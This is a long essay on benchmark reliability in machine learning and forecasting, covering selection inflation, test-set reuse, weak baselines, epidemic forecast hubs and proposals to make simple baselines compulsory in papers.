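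How datasets are grouped can also change how often a model wins. The paper that introduced iTransformer averaged the four ETT datasets into one because they are similar. That is reasonable, but it raised the model's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%.

The choice of error measure can decide which method looks best on a whole dataset. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, print a typical results table for three unnamed methods from 2025. On ETTm1, method A has the lowest MSE at all four horizons and method B has the lowest MAE at all four. Either team could truthfully report that its method won at every horizon under the measure it chose. The MSEs are also nearly identical at 96 steps, where the three methods score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312.

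A weak baseline can make a new method look better as much as a favorable dataset can. DLinear's MSE on Weather at 96 steps was 0.176 in its original paper. Brigato and colleagues got 0.168 with tuning and 0.198 without. Several later papers that used DLinear as a baseline reported 0.195 or 0.196 because they ran it with 96 past values. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that most methods are compared at this window. A new model with an MSE of 0.185 would improve on DLinear's score in those later papers but not on its original score. Leaving out a strong baseline can also overstate progress. Recent papers that claim a new "champion" model generally omit N-BEATS, although it came second among the tuned models in TSLib, the benchmark library that most of them use.

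Brigato and colleagues built a model called iPatch to show how easily a decent model can pass for the best one. It combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. Among six models, it had the best average rank and the second-best average MSE, which many papers would present as a new state of the art. But a Friedman test found no significant difference among the six (p = 0.95). Brigato and colleagues still say that iPatch significantly outperforms iTransformer, with wins on 11 of 14 datasets and a p-value of 0.05. The evidence for that claim is weaker than it sounds, because the exact two-sided p-value for 11 wins out of 14 is 0.057, as in Demšar's example, and this was the most lopsided of the 15 pairs of models.

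### The best of many tries

Suppose ten teams each submit a classifier with a true accuracy of 90%. The test set has 3,600 series, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The team with the luckiest score tops the leaderboard. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would score 90.77% on average (1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77). On new data, the same classifier would average 90%.

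| Equally good tries | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors | With a standard error of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Most of the inflation in a best score comes from the first few tries. Ten tries can be the work of ten teams, or ten versions of one team's method that differ only in a layer width or a random seed. If the team reports its best version next to a single run of the baseline, the table shows an average gain of 0.77 points even if the method is no better than the baseline. If the team also reports the best of ten tries for the baseline, the two inflations cancel on average. The inflation is larger on a small test set. With 400 test series, the standard error is 1.5 points and the best of ten scores is inflated by 2.3 points on average.

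The calculation assumes independent errors, which is too pessimistic when all methods face the same test set, because the luck they share can't help one over another. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $m_n$ is the middle column of the table. With a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten is inflated by 0.34 points instead of 0.77.

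Chance alone can also look like steady progress. If equally good methods appear one after another, the $n$-th has a $1/n$ chance of beating all earlier ones. Among 100 such methods, the expected number of record scores is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/100$, or about 5.2, so roughly four methods after the first would set a new state of the art. The best score would keep rising even though no method was better than the first. Correlation between the scores makes each step smaller but doesn't change the expected number of records.

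Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on 14 real benchmarks for language models. Their main example, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 software tasks and had 173 entries at the time. They drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked all the entries on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full 500. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences, and scaled the result down because a sample of 268 is noisier than one of 500.

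Two entries tied for the top score at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation of that score was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The data can't separate the 13 leading entries. Across the 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

To check the correction, they ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the same entries on the other half. The uncorrected top score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the corrected one by 0.73. The method assumes that tasks are independent draws, and the theory behind it also treats close rivals as exactly tied.

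The inflation in benchmark gains shrinks with the square root of the number of independent tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks. This is a problem for long-horizon forecasting because the overlapping ETT test windows amount to only about four separate trials at 720 steps.

### Reusing one test set

A new test set would remove this luck, but the ETT datasets have had the same test periods since 2021. Published results show which designs do well on those periods, so even researchers who never tune on the test data learn something about it from the papers they read.

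Some researchers tune on the test data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to find out how much that matters. They used eight architectures on each of two image and three text benchmarks. In each of 30 runs per architecture, they drew a new data split and 30 random configurations, then picked the best configuration by validation accuracy and, separately, by test accuracy.

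Tuning a model on the test data always raised its accuracy on average, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points on a small text task. In 35 of the 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When one model was tuned on the test data and its rivals weren't, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. When all the models were tuned on it, only two overtook a rival, and both had been practically tied with the model they passed.

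Consistent cheating is therefore much less harmful than one-sided cheating, which fits the arithmetic above, where inflation on both sides cancels. An honest team is at a disadvantage when its results are compared with published scores from teams that tuned on the test set. The experiment is a limited guide to forecasting because it covers only images and text. It also uses random search, and people who look at each result before choosing the next configuration could overfit more. Fregonara and colleagues cite evidence that the problem may be worse for regression, which includes forecasting.

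In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, after almost a decade of heavy use. They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" considers three possible causes of a drop in accuracy on a new test set: designs that had adapted to the old test set, harder new images, and chance. Chance was unlikely with a sample of 10,000 new images. Adaptation should have hurt the newest models most, because they had benefited from the most tuning on the old images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set went with 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models barely changed. Slightly harder images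 are therefore the better explanation.

Rankings on Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, have also held up. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public leaderboard was a good guide to how teams ranked on private data, even with thousands competing.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) lists two earlier explanations for why test set reuse did so little harm: developers react only when they beat the previous best, which leaks little information, and classification with many classes is harder to overfit. The paper adds that similar models make mistakes on the same images, so their scores are highly correlated and the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ in the formula above is small.

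The first of these reasons weakens when a benchmark reports many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, compared a leaderboard that tracks one overall score with one where users can weight several criteria as they like. The test-set size needed for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there is one score, but with the square root when there are enough criteria. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. Only a few criteria are needed for this effect, since the number required is proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions.

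Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language-model benchmarks with thousands of automated submissions, each of which sent questions at random to one of two models. An attacker who saw only new records in the overall score became a false winner in 49% of trials, coming first on the reused data but not on held-out data. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker also saw the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one beat across the board. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

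A long-horizon forecasting table resembles the second leaderboard. It reports two error measures at four horizons for each of several datasets, so a method can be "best" in many ways. It also has far fewer independent test cases than ImageNet. The good record of image benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to trust small gains on the ETT datasets.

### Similar findings in other fields

The same pattern appears in other fields. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommender systems from leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The remaining one beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Roque and colleagues cite comparable results for text retrieval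 and for metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two items are.

In biology, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested deep networks, including five large pretrained models, that predict how a cell's gene activity changes after researchers alter one or two of its genes. None of the networks beat simple baselines, one of which predicts the effect of altering two genes by adding their separate effects.

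In reply to that result, Miller and colleagues (2025) argued that the field's usual error measures hardly distinguish an informative prediction from an average over all the experiments, and that deep models do beat uninformative baselines on better-calibrated measures. The objection is serious, since anomaly detection has already shown that a bad scoring rule can rank random numbers first. But the baseline is still needed, because its good score drew attention to the measure.

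### Telling real gains from apparent ones

Testing on new data, testing on later dates and re-running experiments independently each expose different faults. New data remove the effects of chance in the old test set and of any adaptation to it, but they don't correct poor tuning of competing models. Researchers who re-run the experiments independently can tune those models properly, but if they use the old test sets, the effects of any adaptation to them remain.

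Accuracy on new data often falls for every method, and the fall alone does little to show whether a gain was real. Recht and colleagues learned more by comparing the gap between models on the old and new ImageNet test sets. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012, scored 56.5% on the old set, and the best model they tested scored 82.9%. On the new images, the two scored 44.0% and 72.2%. Both did much worse, but the gap between them grew from 26.4 points to 28.2, so six years of progress on the most heavily used benchmark in machine learning were real.

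The same check works in forecasting with skill scores. If a model's skill against the seasonal naive forecast is 20% on the old test period and 19% on a new one, the gain has carried over to the new data, even if every raw error doubled. Pretrained forecasters passed a version of this check on TIME's fresh datasets, where TimesFM-2.5 beat TimesFM-2.0 and Chronos-2 beat Chronos-Bolt. Qiao and colleagues take this as evidence of real improvement rather than adaptation to older benchmarks, which is a sound inference for those two pairs.

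In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) point out that embargoes, time cut-offs and private test sets keep test data unseen only for a while, since a benchmark can enter the training data of later models once its organisers release it. They propose altering test series at evaluation time instead, for instance by adding a surge in demand to simulate a heatwave, so that a model can't have seen the exact case before. However, someone has to choose the size and shape of the surge, and a model that does well on invented heatwaves may still forecast real ones badly.

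Forecasting has an advantage over image recognition here, because new test data become available as time passes. A team can publish its forecasts today and let anyone score them next year. The M competitions give the same protection by withholding their test data, which is one reason to trust the M5 result. With thousands of teams competing, the winner's lead over exponential smoothing must include some luck. But the third-placed team gained almost as much with a different kind of model, so luck can't explain most of the lead.

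A model's advantage can also disappear on later data. TimesFM-3 had no advantage over ARIMA on the US economic series that ended after its training data did. But a single new period can make a model look better or worse than it is. Zhao, Xu and Xue note that electricity demand models that had worked well made errors several times their usual size during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Testing on several later periods, with the baselines scored on the same dates, is much safer than testing on one.

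Independent re-runs have confirmed some gains and erased others, and their results sometimes conflict. Moretti and colleagues found that PatchTST kept a clear lead over a shared linear model on Electricity and Traffic. Brigato and colleagues found that DLinear had a slightly lower error than PatchTST on Electricity, 0.162 against 0.164, averaged over the horizons. The two teams used different window lengths and horizons, and Moretti and colleagues gave every model calendar inputs, so both results could be right for their own set-ups. PatchTST's gain is larger on Traffic, but only one team's re-run supports it because Brigato and colleagues did not test that dataset.

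## Should a simple baseline be required?

A later re-run can expose a gain that came from a weak rival, but by then other papers have built on the result. Some researchers therefore want to catch the problem at review, by making a simple baseline compulsory. The argument has five steps:

1. A claim that complexity improved accuracy is a claim about how accurate a forecast could have been without it.
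2. A strong simple baseline is the best available estimate of that accuracy.
3. Running one is cheap.
4. Authors often leave it out.
5. So reviewers and venues should demand it.

Saqur and colleagues make the strongest version of this demand. They want every new forecasting method compared with naive forecasts, well-tuned classical models such as ARIMA, and simple machine-learning models such as DLinear, and they tell reviewers to "reject papers lacking adequate baseline comparisons". They also write that a new method must show clear superiority over the baselines. That is a much stricter requirement, because a paper that reports losing to ARIMA includes the comparison but doesn't show superiority.

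The position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected their paper. According to an appendix, two of the three reviewers agreed with the position and recommended acceptance, and the third was neutral. One reviewer and the area chair, who weighs the reviews, objected that the concerns were already well known. That may be a reason to reject a paper, but it is not an argument against the paper's demand, because if the problem is well known and persists, pointing it out has not been enough.

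### How well the premises hold

Many papers claim only to beat the previous best network, but that matters only if the previous network was good. Saqur and colleagues give the example of Time-LLM, a forecaster built on a language model. Independent reproductions differed from its published results, yet CALF, a method from 2025, used it as a baseline with the original code and set-up. Including a simple method in every table would protect against this problem, because anyone can check its result without relying on earlier papers.

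A baseline gives an upper limit on the gain from complexity, not an exact estimate. Let $E_{\text{new}}$ be the new method's error, $E_b$ the error of the baseline the authors ran, and $E^*$ the error of the best simple method they could have run. Since $E^* \le E_b$,

$$E^* - E_{\text{new}} \le E_b - E_{\text{new}}.$$

The reported gain over a baseline is an upper limit on the true gain. Informer's reported lead over plain ARIMA was 59%, but its true gain turned out to be negative. A required baseline is therefore better at refuting a claim of improvement than at confirming one.

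Simple baselines usually take little work and compute. A naive forecast takes one line of code, and Hyndman describes exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Theta and simple combinations of them as fast and computationally light. Run time can still grow quickly if researchers refit the models at every forecast origin. Automatic ARIMA took about 20 seconds per 100 series in *fev-bench*. At that speed, fitting the 321 Electricity series once would take about a minute, but refitting them for each of roughly 5,200 test windows would take about four days. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the parameters once and feeding in the new values, as they do with a network. They also need to know, for example, that hourly load has a weekly cycle that default ARIMA software will miss, but learning this is much less work than designing a new network.

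The evidence that authors leave baselines out is convincing, but it consists more of examples than counts. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* describes researchers choosing a small set of competing models and often tuning them unevenly. Saqur and colleagues point to papers on long-range exchange-rate forecasts that included only other deep networks. Recent benchmarks do better. TS-Arena's live leaderboard, for instance, has four built-in statistical baselines. Baselines now seem to be missing mainly from papers that introduce a model.

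This shows that authors should run baselines. Whether venues should require them depends on whether a rule would produce good ones. There is some evidence on this from epidemic and weather forecasting.

### Reference forecasts in weather and hydrology

Weather forecasters usually state a forecast's skill relative to a reference, as Mittermaier notes in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (2007). This is a custom rather than a formal rule. Two common references are persistence, the last-value forecast, and climatology, the long-run average for that place and time of year. Mittermaier used simplified scenarios to compare a score based on random forecasts with one based on persistence. The choice of reference changed how good a forecasting system looked, and persistence was the harder test.

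The best reference also depends on how far ahead one forecasts. Suppose temperature departs from climatology with variance $\sigma^2$, and today's departure has correlation $r$ with the departure on the day being forecast. Persistence has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ and climatology has $\sigma^2$, so persistence is better only if $r$ is above 0.5. Adding $r$ times today's departure to climatology gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$, which is never higher than either of the others.

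| Correlation $r$ | Persistence | Climatology | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (soon) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 (far ahead) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The errors are in units of $\sigma^2$. At a correlation of 0.5, a model with an error of 0.80 has a skill score of 20% against both standard references, but its error is larger than that of the blend, which has one fitted parameter. A rule that required beating only the two standard references would accept that model.

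Hydrologists build a baseline into their usual score. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of a river-flow model is a skill score whose reference is the mean observed flow. The score can't be computed without this baseline, but the baseline is weak for rivers with a strong yearly cycle. A model that only repeats the yearly cycle scores 0.9 on a river where the cycle accounts for 90% of the variance in flow, and 0.1 where it accounts for 10%. *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics* (Coderre, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) reports that using the mean as the reference produces strong spatial patterns in the scores. High scores in a region may therefore partly reflect its regular seasons.

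### The baseline in epidemic forecast hubs

Epidemic forecasting comes closest to requiring a simple baseline. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a flu forecasting challenge since 2013. For the 2015–16 season, *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that an average of 14 submitted models did better than predictions based on past seasons.

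In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the hub added its own baseline that May, which forecasts that the coming weeks will match the latest one, with a range of uncertainty based on past weekly changes. The hub ran the baseline itself, so no team could omit it or set it up badly.

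In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, including a baseline that repeated last week's number. Their score extends the absolute error to forecasts given as ranges. Leaving out the baseline, another naive model and the forecast hub's own ensemble of the submitted models, 17 of the remaining 25 models beat the baseline, three of them by 2% or less. The other eight did worse than the baseline, one with more than three times its error. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only model to beat it in every location.

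The baseline was harder to beat at short range. Eleven models had a lower average error one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline's largest errors tended to come in weeks with odd data, such as when a state reported a backlog of deaths all at once. Most other models handled those weeks better, so part of their lead may have come from cleaning the data.

Case forecasts did worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024), Lopez, Cramer and colleagues report that seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level and 11 did nationally. They write in the abstract that most case forecasts outperformed a naive baseline, which doesn't fit the state-level count.

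The hub's ensemble beat the baseline for cases, but its forecasts were still too unreliable to publish. In November 2020, its 95% ranges for state case counts contained the actual number less than half the time, even one week ahead. After more such failures, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. A last-value forecast is easy to beat when cases are doubling, and users also need to know how much to trust a forecast.

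The hubs show that a field can run a baseline routinely, and that doing so identifies models that add nothing. But the results depend heavily on which baseline the organisers pick. *Mind the Baseline* (2025) tested ten kinds of baseline on COVID-19 and influenza forecasts. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline used. None of the ten met all the criteria for a suitable baseline, and some changed the ranking of the models substantially. The European hub's evaluation, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, also says that the right choice is not obvious. For West Nile virus, *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026) uses the hubs' last-value baseline but notes that forecasts based on past years have also been competitive.

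### Token baselines and unsuitable ones

Requiring a simple baseline could lead papers to include baselines that nobody ran carefully. The Informer paper would have met a requirement to include a classical method, because its table had ARIMA. Many recent papers include DLinear but give it only 96 past values. A badly run baseline may even do more harm than a missing one, because a reader who sees ARIMA in the table assumes that the comparison was done properly.

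Venues can reduce this problem by requiring authors to report the baseline's season length, look-back window and number of tuning trials next to those of the new method. Reviewers can then quickly spot a missing weekly cycle. In the hubs and the M competitions, the organisers run the baselines themselves, which is more reliable. Benchmark maintainers could do the same and publish the baseline's error on every test window for authors to download.

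The worry that no baseline suits all data is harder to answer. In *Report the Floor*, Manokhin (2026) proposes a mandatory baseline for forecasts that come with a range. It uses the last value as the forecast and the sizes of past one-step changes to set the range. With 99 past changes, a 95% range extends above and below the last value by the 95th smallest size. In one-step-ahead forecasts of 2,217 series, the baseline beat Conformal Seasonal Pools, Manokhin's own earlier method, on 71% of them. It was about level with quantile regression and lost to methods that adjust their ranges as the data drift.

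On six seasonal datasets with horizons of 24 or 30 steps, the same baseline was the weakest method and Conformal Seasonal Pools the best. Manokhin therefore wants the baseline to match the task, and offers a version that uses only the training data to choose between the last value and the last season at each horizon. That answers much of the objection, because a rule can require a procedure for choosing the baseline instead of a fixed baseline. In his one-step comparison, however, he ran the 19 rival methods at their default settings without tuning them for each dataset, so some of the baseline's wins may be against methods that tuning would have improved.

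Saqur and colleagues match classical methods to types of data: ARIMA or exponential smoothing for trends, seasonal ARIMA for cycles, regime-switching models for series that change abruptly, and GARCH for changing volatility. The list is a useful starting point, but it isn't enough to determine which baseline a paper needs. GARCH models the variance of a series, so it suits a claim about financial risk but adds almost nothing to a comparison of point forecasts. For data whose relationships drift, the list includes online random forests, which are not very simple.

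They also want general forecasting papers that claim skill at weather to compare against specialised models such as GraphCast, a neural network for global weather. That may be right for such claims, but GraphCast is neither simple nor easy to run, so the argument that a baseline takes little work doesn't support requiring it. They also overstate how far ahead papers forecast the standard Weather dataset. They say 30 days or more, but the dataset has a value every ten minutes, so the usual maximum of 720 steps is five days.

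One of their reviewers noted that classical methods have limits when there are many series or many outside variables. This is a good reason not to make ARIMA the only required baseline. A linear regression or a small network is still simple and can take the same outside variables as the new model.

### New ideas and other kinds of claim

New ideas may need time to become competitive. Pure machine-learning methods did badly in M4 but won M5. If venues had accepted only methods that beat simple ones, they would have turned away much of the early work on neural forecasting. This is a strong objection to Saqur and colleagues' demand for clear superiority, but not to requiring papers to report how their methods compare with simple ones. Researchers can report that their method loses to ARIMA today and explain why the idea is still worth pursuing.

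A rule that requires authors to report a simple baseline works only if reviewers accept papers in which the baseline wins. If authors expect a rejection in that case, they have a reason to run the baseline badly, and the rule makes comparisons worse. Saqur and colleagues ask the community to applaud studies in which simpler methods do as well as complex ones.

Some papers don't claim better accuracy. If a paper claims speed, a simple baseline is essential, because it is often the fastest method. If the claim is convenience, as with pretrained models, the fair comparison is with another method that needs no expert, such as automatic ARIMA or the seasonal naive forecast, and it should include how often each method fails badly. A mathematical result, such as Toner and Darlow's proof that several linear forecasters are the same model, needs no baseline.

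Zhao, Xu and Xue want evaluations to show when a model fails, which an average error can hide. They cite the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages disrupted load-forecasting models that had done well on held-out data. A baseline is still useful in such a test because it shows whether the complex model fails more or less badly than a simple one under the same conditions.

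### Whole models or controlled changes

Moretti and colleagues argue that comparing two complete models, even fairly, can't show which part of the better one caused the gain, so they want researchers to change one component at a time. By this argument, adding ARIMA as a baseline doesn't solve the problem, because ARIMA is another complete model.

Moretti and colleagues also present the opposing view. ImageNet and CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, ranked whole systems and still drove progress in image recognition and biology. The M competitions did the same for forecasting, where they showed the value of training one model across many series. Moretti and colleagues accept that ranking whole systems can make sense when researchers can't easily separate the components, but they call the approach extremely brittle.

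Which side is right depends largely on how big the gains are. On ImageNet, the best model that Recht and colleagues tested was 26 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet. An unreported preprocessing choice would explain far less than that, so rankings were informative even when nobody knew what caused the gains. In long-horizon forecasting, the gaps are often no larger than the effect of such choices, so researchers can't rely on rankings in the same way. For example, calendar inputs explain nearly all of iTransformer's lead over PatchTST on the Solar data.

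The M competitions also don't support doing without baselines, since their organisers ran simple methods in every round. One experiment can be both a controlled change and a simple baseline, such as a transformer with a plain layer in place of attention.

### What venues ask for now

NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist with every paper. In the 2025 version, they state whether they have described their data splits and settings, reported error bars, listed their computing resources, and shared code and data. The guidance on code covers scripts for both the new method and the baselines, but no question is about whether the baselines include a simple one. Authors can therefore answer every question on experiments correctly even if they compare only neural networks.

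ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, told its reviewers in 2025 that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. This policy would fit well with a rule that authors must report a baseline but don't have to beat it.

The International Journal of Forecasting, the field's leading journal, says it places strong emphasis on empirical studies and evaluation. Its guidance for empirical papers asks authors to describe their method and data well enough for others to repeat the study, and to share their code and data. Shared code makes a missing baseline easier to add later, but someone still has to add it, and the paper may have hundreds of citations by then.

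### Three possible rules

| Required baseline | A case it would have exposed | What could still get through | Claims it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value and seasonal naive forecasts | Autoformer losing to the last value on exchange rates | A network that beats naive forecasts but loses to a long autoregression | Any claim of forecasting accuracy |
| A tuned classical method suited to the data | Informer losing to seasonal ARIMA | A gain that comes from extra inputs, such as the prices and holidays in M5 | "This method is more accurate than established practice" |
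| The simplest model with the same inputs | TimeMixer only matching a plain network on Electricity | A new model and its simple version that both lose to ARIMA | "This component improves forecasts" |

Naive forecasts suit a universal rule because they need no tuning and leave little to argue about. Running both the plain and seasonal versions also avoids a debate over whether a series is seasonal. An editor or a program can check that they are in the table. For probabilistic forecasts, Manokhin's ranges could fill the same role.

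The other two requirements should depend on the claim, because they involve more work and more judgement. A company choosing a forecasting system needs the comparison with a tuned classical method, and doesn't much care which component helped. A researcher who proposes a new kind of attention needs the comparison with the simplest model that uses the same inputs. A paper that claims both better forecasts and a useful new component should include both comparisons. Authors who think a baseline makes no sense for their data should be able to omit it if they explain why, so that reviewers can judge the reason.

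The same division between a universal baseline and a stronger one works outside forecasting. For classification, the universal baseline could be a classifier that uses only the mean and standard deviation of each series, and the stronger one, for papers that claim better accuracy in general, could be tuned nearest-neighbour classification. For anomaly detection, random scores should be compulsory, because they would have exposed the point-adjustment problem years earlier. The stronger baseline could be a one-line threshold or the principal-component error.

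Authors should also choose the baseline before they see the results. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* was registered in advance and used three baselines of varying complexity. Most machine-learning papers don't need formal registration, but benchmark maintainers can provide the same protection by fixing the baselines for everyone.

A good rule would treat a missing baseline differently from a method that loses to the baseline. If the baseline is missing or clearly misconfigured, reviewers should ask for it before accepting the paper, and reject the paper if the authors refuse. If the new method loses, the authors should change the claim, and reviewers should judge what remains. The COVID-19 hub's evaluation worked in much the same way, listing all eight models that did worse than repeating last week's number, along with their scores.
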